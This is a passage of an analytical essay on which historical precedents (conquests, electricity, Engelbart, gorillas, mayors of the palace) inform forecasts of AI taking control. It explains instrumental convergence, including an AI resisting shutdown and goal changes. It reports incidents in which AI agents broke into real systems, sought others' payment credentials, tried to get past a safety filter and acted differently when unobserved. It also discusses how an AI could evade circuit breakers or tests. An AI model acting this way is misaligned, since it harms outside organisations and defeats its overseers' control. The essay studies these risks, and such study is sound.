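Yudkowsky's approach also has a problem, because saying that AI and a precedent have different causes requires a theory of those causes, and the theory may be wrong. Hanson and Yudkowsky's argument about the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart shows how much the conclusion can depend on that theory. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. His team created the computer mouse and an early form of hypertext, and presented both in a famous 1968 demonstration. Hanson thought that if rapid self-improvement could let a small group take over the world, this team should have had a good chance. Instead it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. He concluded that tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

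Yudkowsky found the comparison between Engelbart's team and AI flabbergasting. Engelbart's tools had not changed the engineers' brains, he argued, while an AI system could rewrite the algorithms it thinks with, then use the improved ones to rewrite them again. He and Hanson agreed on what had happened to the team. But whether the team's experience is evidence about AI depends on whether a system that can rewrite its own thinking still needs thousands of small insights from elsewhere, which is what they were debating.

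Yudkowsky's own judgement of which similarities are deep has not always held up well. *Failure by Analogy*, also from 2008, attacked the idea that neural networks were promising because they resemble the human brain. He wrote that a standard network resembles biology about as much as a voodoo doll resembles its victim, and asked why people did not compare it to an earthworm's brain instead. Neural networks trained by the same basic method now underlie the most capable AI systems. Yudkowsky may still have been right that the resemblance was a bad argument, since these networks work quite differently from brains, but his essay would have misled anyone who used it to predict where machine intelligence would come from.

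### What would each side accept as evidence?

In December 2008, Hanson wrote that new abstractions are easy to invent, so we should test whether they give useful insight into things we know a lot about before applying them to less familiar things. Someone with a theory of how Einstein made his great leaps, for example, should first check it against ordinary insights, which are far more common. By this standard, Yudkowsky would need to show that his ideas about self-improvement explain the progress of familiar things, such as firms or research fields, better than existing economics does.

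Yudkowsky asked how that rule would have handled the arrival of human intelligence, using only ideas that could have been tested beforehand. Hanson granted that some hypothetical observers might not have had enough evidence to do a decent job. This concession matters because the rule might then fail for the event that many people treat as the closest precedent for advanced AI.

Yudkowsky also objected that the same history can confirm more than one abstraction. Suppose a quantity was 1, 2 and 4 in three successive years. One forecaster says that it doubles each year and expects 8 next, while another says that the yearly increase grows by one each time and expects 7. Both rules fit the record exactly. He admitted that he could have used the same trick by resting his whole case on the sharp rise in ability from chimpanzees to humans, which would have sounded like a verified historical fact.

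He said what would count against him. According to his analysis, an AI system that improved itself from stupidity to the level of a very smart human should not then stop. Programmers also should not be able to push a system smoothly past human level without it ever gaining insight into its own workings and taking off. He also ruled out a scenario he attributed to Hanson, in which many specialised AIs trade skills and the gains spread through the whole world economy. He thought programmers could possibly push a system smoothly up to average human ability, but he considered this less likely and said it would count against him to some degree. Language models have so far improved in roughly this way, with human developers training one generation after another.

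Hanson's forecast is harder to refute. When asked how surprised he would be if his growth series didn't continue, he put the chance of that at between a quarter and a half. If the next jump were much larger than the series predicts, or never came, that would be only weak evidence against his method. Hanson is honest about how weak a short series is, but this also means that the series does little to rule out Yudkowsky's scenario.

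In the 2010 post, Yudkowsky complained that people were using the outside view to end arguments. A LessWrong user called taw had classed belief in an intelligence explosion with beliefs in the coming of a new world, and claimed that such beliefs had a success rate of 0%. Hanson used his growth series as the reference class. Yudkowsky said that if he had to pick a class, he would pick great changes in how optimisation works, such as the origin of life and the shift from evolution to human design. He called this kind of dispute "reference class tennis". Whatever happens, someone will be able to say afterwards that it resembled their precedent and not the others.

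Hanson replied in the comments that he had never tried to end the conversation, and that his case had always rested on more than one projection. He described inside and outside views as ends of a continuum that differ in the abstractions they use. He said people should openly discuss how reliable and ambiguous each abstraction is and how well it has worked before. Yudkowsky wanted people to remove the labels, list the bare events, and see how much those events suggest about AI. He thought the inference from agriculture to self-improving AI would then look weak.

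In the same comments, Hanson said the obvious outside view of contact with aliens was past contact between societies. Yudkowsky asked why he didn't instead use the trend towards more peaceful contact as technology advances, which would predict extremely peaceful aliens. He noted that Hanson reasoned in much this way when arguing that AIs would trade with people. Yudkowsky suspected that people first decide what they expect, then look for a reference class that supports it.

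Yudkowsky also considered testing the inside and outside views on past disagreements about the future. He expected the outside view to lose its advantage as the cases became less alike and their causes differed more. But he worried that defenders of the outside view could pick a reference class after learning the outcome, and that defenders of the inside view could pick the one prophet who had been right. He therefore wanted both sides to agree on a method and state their predictions before looking. Such a test would be much better than more argument about farming, though somebody would still have to decide in which historical cases the causes had changed.

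Hanson has kept to his approach. In 2023 he restated the forecast in a passage quoted in a critical reply, *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*. He wrote that if past trends continue, the world economy will probably enter a transition in the next few centuries that lasts about a decade, and may afterwards double every few months or faster. This is vaguer about the date than his 2008 article and allows for slower growth. In another recent post, *Vet Abstractions*, he says his main criticism of discussions of AI risk is that they use untested abstractions.

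That criticism also applies to similarity criteria, because a feature such as agency is an abstraction too. Forecasters should check whether the feature made a difference in cases with known outcomes before using it to decide which precedents count.

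## Do agency and a capability gap decide which precedents count?

People who think conquests or the spread of modern humans are a better guide to AI than electricity usually argue either that conquerors and modern humans pursued goals or that they were more capable than those they displaced.

### Agency

An agent chooses actions to bring about goals, over many steps and without step-by-step direction. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) uses a slightly narrower notion, in which an agent makes and carries out plans, in pursuit of objectives, based on a model of the world. By that standard AlphaGo, a program that beat the world's best Go players, is an agent and a thermostat isn't. Carlsmith adds a second condition, strategic awareness, which means that the system's model covers what would happen if the system gained or lost power over people. AlphaGo doesn't meet it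 because its model covers only the Go board.

Suppose a shoe company gives an AI system the goal of raising sales over the next two years, and the system understands how the company works. If the managers switch it off, it can do nothing more for sales. If they change its goal to cutting costs, sales will probably suffer. A larger budget and more computing power would help. So the plans that score best on sales will tend to be ones in which the system stays on, keeps its goal and gets more resources, even if it has no fear of death or desire for power. Writers on AI risk call this instrumental convergence, because agents with very different final goals would have reason to want the same means.

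The argument is weaker for some goals than for others. A system that has to translate one letter by noon gains almost nothing from a bigger budget, and if its owner cancels the letter, its planning may end there. The pressure to resist correction comes from long-term goals or goals that the system can always serve a little better. This pressure matters only if the system can foresee the correction and do something about it.

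If all of this holds, people could lose control because the system works against their attempts to regain it. Electricity and nuclear weapons lack this mechanism, which is why people who use agency as a test leave them out. Electricity has killed many people, but it did not adapt when engineers insulated wires and fitted fuses, so those precautions kept working. Carlsmith says much the same of nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. He thinks germs and computer viruses come closer, though they lack the relevant kind of intelligence. Our success in making electricity safer is therefore poor evidence about whether we could control something that plans around our precautions.

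Other species, conquerors, states and corporations all pass the test. So do many cases that rarely come up in arguments about AI, because people have always relied on agents they did not fully control. In 1250 the Mamluks, slave soldiers whom the sultans of Egypt had bought and trained, overthrew the ruling dynasty. But most armies obey their governments most of the time, and most hired managers do not steal the firm. A forecaster who excludes electricity because it lacks agency and then adds only the Mamluks makes the same mistake as one who counts only successful invasions.

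Forecasters also have to say whose agency they mean. A nuclear bomb has no goals, but the governments that own bombs do, and in August 1945 Japan surrendered to a government that had just used two. The combine harvesters in the Malaysian village that James Scott described had no goals either, but the landowners who rented them did. Both cases are reasonable precedents for people using machines to take control from other people, but bad ones for machines taking control themselves.

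### Could AI be capable without being an agent?

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that very capable AI need not be an agent. In his model, developers build AI systems that perform tasks. Research and development also consists of tasks, so developers can automate more and more of it, and AI will then speed up its own improvement. This improvement takes place across many specialised tools, much as it does now across many research groups, so no single system has to rewrite itself. Eventually people could have a service for almost any task, including developing new services.

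Drexler calls this comprehensive AI services. A translation system, one of his examples, could be better than any human translator and draw on very broad knowledge of the world while doing nothing except translate. People could also build agents, but as one product among many, and Drexler argued that general-purpose agents would offer no compelling value over the services. He expected the services to bring ample risks, because they could empower bad actors, make addictive products easier to build and help somebody develop dangerous agents.

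If Drexler is right, the agency test supports using general technologies as precedents, and forecasters should give them more weight. The most capable AI systems would lack agency, as electricity and steam power do.

Carlsmith gives three reasons to expect agents anyway. Many valuable jobs, such as running a business or a military campaign, seem to require planning in a changing world. Training a system with a broad understanding of the world, then adapting it to particular jobs, may be the most efficient way to automate them. A sufficiently sophisticated system may also plan whether or not its developers wanted it to. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, lists similar reasons that people give, along with "coherence arguments", which suggest that a system with some goal-directedness may become more goal-directed over time.

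Carlsmith also doubts that splitting work among AI services removes the agent. One system might propose company strategies, another predict their effect on earnings, a third predict whether a panel of people would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth break the chosen strategy into tasks for further systems. Together, these systems would be trying to raise the company's earnings, even though no single one would be. Having people do some of the steps, such as the ethical check, would be a real safeguard, but Carlsmith expects pressure to remove them as they begin to slow down the rest of the process.

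He is less sure of this than the argument suggests. He notes that people have often claimed an AI system would need a certain ability for a task because humans use that ability for it, and that such claims have a quite poor record. He would be substantially reassured if planning agents turned out not to be especially useful.

Developers have since gone a long way towards building agents. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025), a working paper updated in July 2026, cites a survey of 1,000 developers of business AI in which 99% said they were exploring or developing AI agents. But Chai and Railton say people still set most of these systems' goals, and the systems are free only to choose sub-goals and carry out plans. For example, a passenger names the destination, and a driverless taxi decides how to get there. Part of Drexler's picture therefore still holds, since an agent with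 a bounded task is still providing a service.

### How AI agents behaved when nobody was directing them

In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into other organisations' real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. Testers had asked the models to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target and had told them that they had no internet access, but a misconfigured test environment gave them access. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and no person intervened between actions.

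These runs easily meet the definition of agency. They also contain small examples of the behaviour that instrumental convergence predicts. Claude Mythos 5 needed a phone number to get an email account. The number cost money, so the model looked for cryptocurrency and tried to use other people's payment credentials. When that failed, it found a free email provider. Anthropic later resumed the run at points where a safety filter would have blocked the model's actions. Mythos 5 often tried to get round the block, but only with fairly simple changes.

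But Anthropic found no sign that any model had goals beyond the exercise. None tried to coordinate with other agents or hide what it had done. The company described the failures as recklessness, in which the models kept at the task even when this could do harm, and biased reasoning, in which they read the evidence in whatever way let them continue. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It went ahead much less often when Anthropic replayed parts of the run with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realised that the systems were real, but carried on in most of the replays. Mythos 5 stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

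Anthropic was judging its own products and relied partly on the models' written reasoning, which does not record everything that affects their behaviour. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answers. Even so, the findings fit a salesman who forges signatures to meet his quota better than they fit a conquistador, who came for gold and land and would have wanted them whatever his king asked for.

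The behaviour also varies widely between systems built by the same company. In a simulated version of one such exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic was cautious about how far these rates would carry over to real systems, partly because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating that the environment was simulated. All three models are agents, so agency alone doesn't determine how an AI system treats limits.

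Agency is hard to use as a test because we have to decide how much of it a precedent needs. Chai and Railton describe agency as a profile of seven capacities, each of which comes in degrees. They include representing one's surroundings, having goals, planning, learning from feedback and acting without outside control. A sponge larva has a low profile, but it swims towards light, dodges threats and finds a place on the reef to settle. A robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room also has a low profile. If the larva has enough agency to count as a precedent for AI, so does nearly every animal that ever lived. If a precedent must be able to choose its own final goals, most current AI systems fail the test, and so does a soldier who only follows orders.

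People could lose control of a system that can foresee a correction and act to prevent it, so a precedent should count as agentic if one party could foresee and prevent the other's attempts to correct it. Carlsmith sets his conditions with this reasoning in mind, though he lists muddy abstractions about agency among the most likely ways for arguments like his to mislead. Mythos 5 showed a weak form of this behaviour when it tried to get round a filter, and the Mamluks showed a strong form in their coup.

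### The capability gap

The other feature, a capability gap, is how far one party exceeds the other in the abilities that decide a conflict or competition between them. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared our possible future to the position of gorillas. Humans dominate other species because the human brain has some capabilities that other animals' brains lack, and the fate of the gorillas now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves. If machines came to surpass us in general intelligence, our fate would likewise depend on what they did. Bostrom thought humanity has one advantage, though, because it gets to make the first move.

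The gorillas are in this position because they do not understand what is happening to them, not because they are weak. Bostrom said in a 2015 talk (transcribed by Digitalcast) that a chimpanzee is about twice as strong as a fit man, pound for pound. A gorilla can charge at a logger, but it cannot challenge a logging permit because it does not know that permits exist. A much more capable AI system might likewise beat people by using options they had not thought of.

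Carlsmith finds this argument suggestive but far from conclusive. He points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled their fate. The same is true of almost any pair of species with a large difference in intelligence. Octopuses eat some clams, for example, but do not control the lives of the rest. If the reference class is every case of a more intelligent species living alongside a less intelligent one, the base rate for control is close to zero, and humans are the exception.

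Bostrom's defenders can reply that the size of the gap matters less than which abilities the more capable species has. Humans plan years ahead, learn from people long dead and cooperate with strangers, and chimpanzees do very little of this. Perhaps a species gains control over others only once it can do these things. This is plausible, but it replaces a gap with a threshold that only one known species has crossed. Carlsmith adds that a single human without tools or education would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. Much of people's advantage over chimpanzees therefore comes from culture. Developers train AI systems on enormous amounts of human writing, so these systems start with a good deal of that culture.

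Even past the threshold, the more capable side does not always have control. People have removed every mouse from sub-Antarctic Macquarie Island but not from London, although the capability gap between people and mice is the same in both places.

Carlsmith thinks another difference matters more than the mice. Chimpanzees did not steer human evolution, whereas people decide how to build and train AI systems. Under the test for precedents set out earlier, this difference counts against the gorilla comparison if it would block the mechanism, which depends on how well the steering works. Anthropic's testing before release did not lead it to expect behaviour as bad as that of Mythos 5, so developers do not yet steer very precisely. They did respond with new tests and training, though, and chimpanzees had no chance to make such corrections.

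### What kind of gap, and measured against whom?

Bostrom's argument concerns a gap in general intelligence. If a precedent must involve such a gap, the conquest of Mexico doesn't count, because the Spaniards and the Aztecs had the same kind of brain. Spain had specific advantages, such as steel, horses, ocean-going ships and resistance to smallpox. Even the spread of modern humans becomes a doubtful precedent, since archaeologists disagree about whether Neanderthals were less intelligent. Anyone who counts the conquests as precedents must accept that a narrower gap is enough.

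*Not all capabilities will be created equal*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, defends the narrower version. It proposes watching for "strategically superhuman" agents, which would be better than the best groups of humans at acting in the real world. They would need to predict people accurately, persuade them, build coalitions, and plan and gather resources over years. Other abilities would matter much less, since an AI system that is hopeless at physically solving a Rubik's Cube, for example, can pay someone to do it. Carlsmith's similar condition is that AI outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that confer power, such as science, military strategy, hacking or persuasion.

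The capability-gap standard is much harder to meet when the comparison is with groups of people instead of individuals. A large corporation is overwhelmingly more capable than one person, but a government can fine it, break it up or close it, so corporations count as precedents only if the gap is measured against individuals. Carlsmith agrees that the most powerful human actors have always been groups equipped with technology. But he adds that AI systems could form groups and build technology too, and that human abilities limit a human corporation in ways that would not limit one made up entirely of AIs. The fair comparison seems to be between groups of humans and groups of AIs.

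People also become more capable. In the comments on the LessWrong essay, a reader asked whether people equipped with AI would keep raising the bar, so that no independent agent ever crossed it. The author thought this possible but did not rely on it, because AI systems could adopt many of the same aids. A precedent with a fixed gap, such as people and gorillas, has nothing comparable, since gorillas never enlisted humans to advise them.

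### How large is the gap in late 2026?

AI is already well ahead of human experts on some tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) lists among AI's recent achievements a reported formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Mathematicians have worked on the hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, since the nineteenth century.

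Yet the same paper is about how AI fails at easy things. Kelly and colleagues wrote 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got between 96% and 98% right on a single try. The researchers also grouped the questions into families of four close variants and tested whether a model could consistently get a whole family right across repeated tries. On this test, the same five models averaged 85.8%. Across all 18 models, visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The researchers kept only questions that grew out of one an earlier model had got wrong, so the paper is good evidence that such weaknesses exist but a poor guide to how common they are.

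AI models' performance is uneven even within vision. *HumanSightBench* (2026) reports that their accuracy at counting things in images ranges from 4.6% to 27.5%, and stays low as their overall accuracy rises. But on *FlowBench* (2026), which tests judgements about distance and position in real images, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did better than people. It correctly answered 85.6% of questions about whether objects were within a certain distance, compared with 71.3% for the human participants. This comparison is rough because the people and the models answered different subsets of the questions.

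These results affect the capability gap mainly through reliability, because tasks like counting mugs are unlikely to decide a struggle for power themselves. Suppose a plan has fifty steps and fails if any step fails. An agent that succeeds at each step 98% of the time completes the plan only 36% of the time, while one that succeeds 99.9% of the time completes it 95% of the time. In practice, a failed step doesn't always ruin a plan, because an agent can notice the failure and try something else, as Mythos 5 did when it could not pay for a phone number.

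The cybersecurity incidents bear more directly on strategy. Hacking is on Carlsmith's list of tasks that confer power, and the models did it well enough to enter real systems. But the internal research model, after testing at length whether the internet it could reach was real, wrongly concluded that it was inside a full replica. That is a serious strategic error, though it may not reflect a lack of ability. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 individual pieces of evidence from its own run, without the context, they were much more likely to recognise a real system. None of the three benchmarks measures persuasion, building coalitions or planning over years, the skills in which a capability gap would matter most.

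### Can anyone measure a gap before the outcome?

A forecaster can use a capability gap to decide which precedents count only if they can recognise the gap without knowing who won. By the usual measures of military strength, the United States had an enormous advantage over North Vietnam, but American troops left in 1973 and the North won the war two years later. If we explain this by saying that the ability that mattered was endurance, and that North Vietnam had more of it, then "capability" is just a name for whatever the winner had, and every conflict will confirm that the more capable side wins.

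The conquest of Mexico also shows that decisive capabilities can be hard to identify in advance. In 1519 Hernán Cortés landed with a few hundred men in an empire of millions. Nobody comparing the two forces beforehand would have listed resistance to smallpox among the decisive abilities, because nobody understood how the disease spread. Carlsmith acknowledges the problem, saying that he has not heard of a capability threshold that is both necessary and sufficient for danger and doubts that there is one.

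Forecasters can reduce the problem by choosing their measures in advance. They could rate the sides in many past conflicts on wealth, weapons, organisation and knowledge of each other, without looking at the results, and then check how often the higher-rated side took control. Until someone does this, a claim that AI will have "the abilities that matter" is partly a prediction about the outcome.

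### Is either feature necessary or sufficient?

Agency and a capability gap aren't enough, separately or together, for one group to take control from another. Most agents never take control from anyone, chimpanzees haven't taken control from mice despite a large advantage, and the United States had both agency and a large advantage in Vietnam and still lost. Carlsmith's estimates for AI are consistent with this. In 2021 he put the chance that advanced planning systems with strategic awareness would be feasible by 2070 at about 65%, and the chance of an existential catastrophe from them by then at about 5%, which implies a chance of about 8% once such systems are feasible. He later raised the 5% to more than 10%, which would make the conditional figure more than 15% if the 65% stayed the same. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about whether people would deploy such systems, whether the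 systems would seek power, and whether people could correct them in time. It may also matter how cheaply the systems can be copied, how fast they act and how much they still need people.

A precedent can count without a capability gap, because people sometimes hand control over. The Merovingian kings of the Franks left more and more of the work of government to officials called mayors of the palace. In 751 one mayor, Pepin, deposed the king and took the throne. The mayors didn't need to be cleverer than the kings, because they already ran the kingdom. If governments and companies gradually let AI systems make their decisions, the systems could end up in the mayors' position without outwitting anyone.

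Whether a precedent must involve an agent depends on the outcome in question. Labourers can lose their livelihood to a harvester, and a population can lose its independence partly because of a virus, though neither has goals. But a system that keeps power by resisting people's efforts to take it back has to be an agent, almost by definition. It is therefore reasonable to exclude electricity as a precedent for AI systems seizing control for themselves. A technology without goals can still be a good precedent for how the owners of AI systems might use them to control everyone else.

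## What do copying, speed and dependence on people change?

It took about twenty years to raise each of the Spaniards who conquered Mexico. They thought no faster than the Aztecs and could not have won without local allies. Advanced AI could differ in all these respects, which is why forecasters also consider copying, speed and dependence on human cooperation.

### Copying

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Anyone who has the file and enough suitable chips can run the model, and every copy is equally skilled. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) contrasts this with human expertise, which takes years of training and which nobody can copy directly. A company can run another thousand copies of a model by getting more hardware, without the hiring it would need to add a thousand engineers.

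The number of copies can matter as much as their ability. *Counting AGIs*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, considers the first AI systems that can do most of the intellectual work people do. If each one needed enormous computing power, only a few could run at once, and the world would at first look almost unchanged. A hundred million copies, each as productive as a typical American worker, would have an effect similar to doubling the US workforce.

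In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) of the research group Epoch AI estimated how many copies of AI agents the hardware will allow. They started from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, whose supply limits the production of AI chips, and calculated how many chips manufacturers could build from 2025 through 2027 and how many agents each chip could run at once. Agents based on today's most capable models, running day and night, could work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees, compared with about 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. Since a week has 168 hours and a full-time employee works about 40 of them, that amount of work would take very roughly 33 million to 170 million agents. The same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents based on a cheaper model.

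These figures count hours, and an agent's hour may be worth much less than a person's. In a November 2026 test described in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, researchers gave six leading models real tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. But Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Capacity to run agents therefore doubled about every five and a half months, far faster than any human population has ever grown. Even so, Sevilla found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for what AI models produce seems to be growing much faster than supply, so hardware already limits the number of copies in practice.

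Copying affects control partly because it lets the number of AI workers grow quickly. An AI system that was seeking power and had money for chips could add trained workers in minutes, while Cortés had to wait for ships. Copies are also hard to recall. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, or somebody steals them, switching off the original machine does not stop the copies. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber skills. Even if a company keeps a dangerous hacking ability behind its own filters, other people may be able to download a model with a similar ability about half a year later.

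Germs and computer worms can copy themselves quickly, unlike conquerors and rival species. In November 1988 a graduate student named Robert Morris released a program that spread by itself across the early internet. A design flaw made it install itself on the same machines again and again, which slowed perhaps 6,000 of them, about a tenth of the network, to a crawl. People got rid of it within days, partly because every copy worked the same way. Programmers at a few universities took one copy apart and sent out fixes that worked against the rest.

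Identical copies also have identical weaknesses. Irish farmers grew potatoes by planting pieces of earlier potatoes, so a large part of the crop was genetically uniform. When blight arrived in 1845, it destroyed the crop across the country, and about a million people died in the famine that followed. AI copies could similarly fail together. Suppose an AI system checks plans for safety and misses 10% of the dangerous ones. Three such checkers deciding by majority would miss only 2.8% if they made their mistakes independently, but still 10% if they were copies that always missed the same plans. Real copies would probably fall in between, since Claude Mythos 5 did not always act the same way when Anthropic replayed parts of its break-ins.

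Copies of an AI might cooperate with each other more easily than soldiers do, because a general has to win the loyalty of each soldier separately. But this depends on their goals. Copies that are all trying to raise the same company's sales have a common goal, while copies bargaining for a buyer and a seller have opposite goals despite having the same weights. Having the same weights is therefore not enough reason to assume that copies will form an army, though a developer who trained a hidden goal into one would have trained it into all of them.

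Copying also helps the people in charge. No ruler in the human precedents could make a thousand copies of a minister suspected of disloyalty and offer each a different bribe, but AI developers can do almost exactly this with a model. Such tests have limits, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it. Developers can also look inside a model, change its weights and replace every copy on their own machines.

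The main objection to using replicability as a test is that copying is common and usually harmless. Books, for example, can be copied indefinitely but have never taken control from people. Copying multiplies whatever a system already does, including its mistakes. It therefore seems better to use replicability to judge how large a failure could become, and how hard it would be to undo, than to decide which precedents count.

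### Three kinds of speed

People who say that AI is fast may mean that it thinks quickly, that its abilities are growing quickly, or that it is spreading quickly through the economy. Each can happen without the others, so a precedent may match AI in only one of these ways.

Speed of thought matters because the slower side may not be able to respond in time. Polynesian settlers reached New Zealand around 1300, and within a couple of centuries they had hunted the moa, a group of large flightless birds, to extinction. The moa had never met human hunters and could become wary of them only through natural selection, which takes many generations, while the hunters could learn a better method in an afternoon. An AI system that finishes a week's planning in a minute could have a similar advantage over a committee that meets weekly.

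People can sometimes make up for being slow by preparing. On 6 May 2010 American share prices fell by about 9% and recovered most of the loss within roughly half an hour, as automated traders bought and sold too fast for anyone at the exchanges to work out what was happening and stop it in time. But the exchange for an important futures contract had already set its system to halt trading if prices began to move too violently. The system stopped trading for five seconds, and prices then began to recover. This precedent is encouraging, but the trading programs were not trying to get around the halt. A system that was might have sold a little more slowly to avoid triggering it.

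The most direct evidence on the growth of capabilities is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's team spent 11 weeks studying internal data on models, computing power and staffing, read staff surveys and interviewed roughly 15 employees (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR estimated that Anthropic is now improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not explain this. It tentatively estimated that help from AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably played a larger part in late 2025.

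The estimate is very uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times if the analysis includes models from other companies. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, so outsiders cannot fully check the conclusion.

Even a doubling would mean that AI is helping Anthropic's researchers a great deal, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but took no part in the study. Capability depends on training compute and better algorithms, so if compute grows at rate c and the gains from algorithms grow at rate m, capability grows at c + m. To double that rate without adding compute any faster, the gains from algorithms have to grow at 2(c + m) − c, which is 2 + c/m times their old rate. That is three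 times as fast if compute and algorithms used to contribute equally, and two and a half times if compute contributed half as much as algorithms.

Cotra allows for uncertainty by assuming that progress is two to three times as fast. But researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing power are equally important, progress rises only with the square root of labour, so doubling the pace takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. Ideas also get harder to find once researchers have used up the easy ones. Her rough guess is that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive. This is close to the twelvefold gain that staff report informally, though people often misjudge how much a tool helps them.

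In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) thinks this gives AI too much credit. A company whose researchers became much faster would also want to give them more computing power for experiments. In the model he uses, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so if both inputs grow in the same proportion, computing power accounts for 45% of the gain. Once he allows for this, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. His objection matters for choosing precedents because chips come from factories that people run, so the acceleration depends more on people if it depends more on chips.

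These results bear on Hanson and Yudkowsky's argument about Douglas Engelbart, whose tools for building better tools never gave his team a decisive lead. AI now seems to speed up building better AI, which counts against using Engelbart's team as a precedent. But Anthropic still relies on thousands of employees and a great many chips, so it does not closely resemble the single self-rewriting program Yudkowsky described. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) concludes that a speed-up of this size rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power would hold back AI research. He thinks such a shortage could still do so later, and that an intelligence explosion is far from inevitable.

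Rapid growth in capabilities also doesn't mean that the danger is already high. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### How fast does AI spread?

Many economists and computer scientists expect AI to change the world slowly, however fast its abilities grow. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) give the best-known version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology*. They also count electricity and the internet as normal, so the word doesn't mean minor. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the products that companies build with those methods, and both from adoption, which moves only as fast as people, firms and institutions can change. In slides based on the paper,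 Narayanan says AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades."

People who expect the gains from AI to come slowly use electricity as their model. Factory owners who first bought electric motors often replaced a steam engine with one large motor, kept the same shafts and belts, and gained little. The large gains came decades later, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the order of the work. A company that adds a chatbot to its existing procedures may be making the same mistake. A hospital or a railway also has good reasons to test a new system for years before relying on it.

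If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, precedents like electricity should count for more, because people would have time to notice problems and correct them. Some evidence from 2026 fits their view. Surveys by Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos found no detectable increase between June and September in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident, although AI models had become much better at hacking.

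Other evidence suggests that AI is spreading much faster than electricity did. According to Epoch AI, the share of new mathematics papers whose authors acknowledged using AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, and 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use of AI more than doubled and that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology did. But mathematicians can start using a chatbot without rebuilding anything, so they are a poor guide to how quickly hospitals will change. Li and Bye's revenue figures are a better test. They say the leading AI developers' revenues are growing about fivefold a year, which would bring them to roughly $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. Even that would be much less than the hardware now on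 order could earn at current prices, so either customers will adopt AI faster still or companies will have built too much.

AI companies also do not have to wait for hospitals or railways to change before they use AI to build better AI. Epoch AI found that the value of the coding agents that OpenAI's researchers use has recently been doubling about every month. Progress inside a few companies can therefore be very fast even if adoption elsewhere is slow. Such rapid progress also leaves the rest of society with less experience of each model before a much better one replaces it.

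*AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's impacts may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that even the Industrial Revolution is too small a comparison, because people moved to work that used their brains when machines replaced muscle power, and it is unclear what they would move to once machines replace brain power too.

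The critics seem right about this. How long a technology takes to spread shows how much time people have to respond, but not what they will be responding to. A slow change can still end in a loss of control if nobody stops it. Electricity took decades to spread and left people in charge, but the mayors of the palace took more than a century to displace the Merovingian kings.

A forecaster should therefore judge speed relative to how quickly the weaker side can respond. Five seconds was enough in the 2010 crash because the exchange had decided in advance how to respond. Several generations were too few for the moa to adapt, and years may be too short for a legislature that takes longer than that to define AI.

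### Needing people

In late 2026, AI systems need people for nearly everything that happens outside a computer. People mine the metals, make the chips, build the data centres, run the power stations and replace the parts that fail. An AI system cannot own a bank account or sign a contract in its own name, so it needs a person or company to act for it. Mythos 5 ran into this limit when it needed a phone number to open an email account.

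This dependence could protect people because they can refuse to cooperate. According to Roman tradition, the plebeians, who made up most of the army, left the city during a war in 494 BC and refused to return. The patricians were richer and held nearly all the offices, but they could not defend Rome without soldiers, so they agreed to let the plebeians elect tribunes as their protectors. If AI developers or AI systems act against most people's interests, electricians and chip engineers may be able to win concessions by refusing to work.

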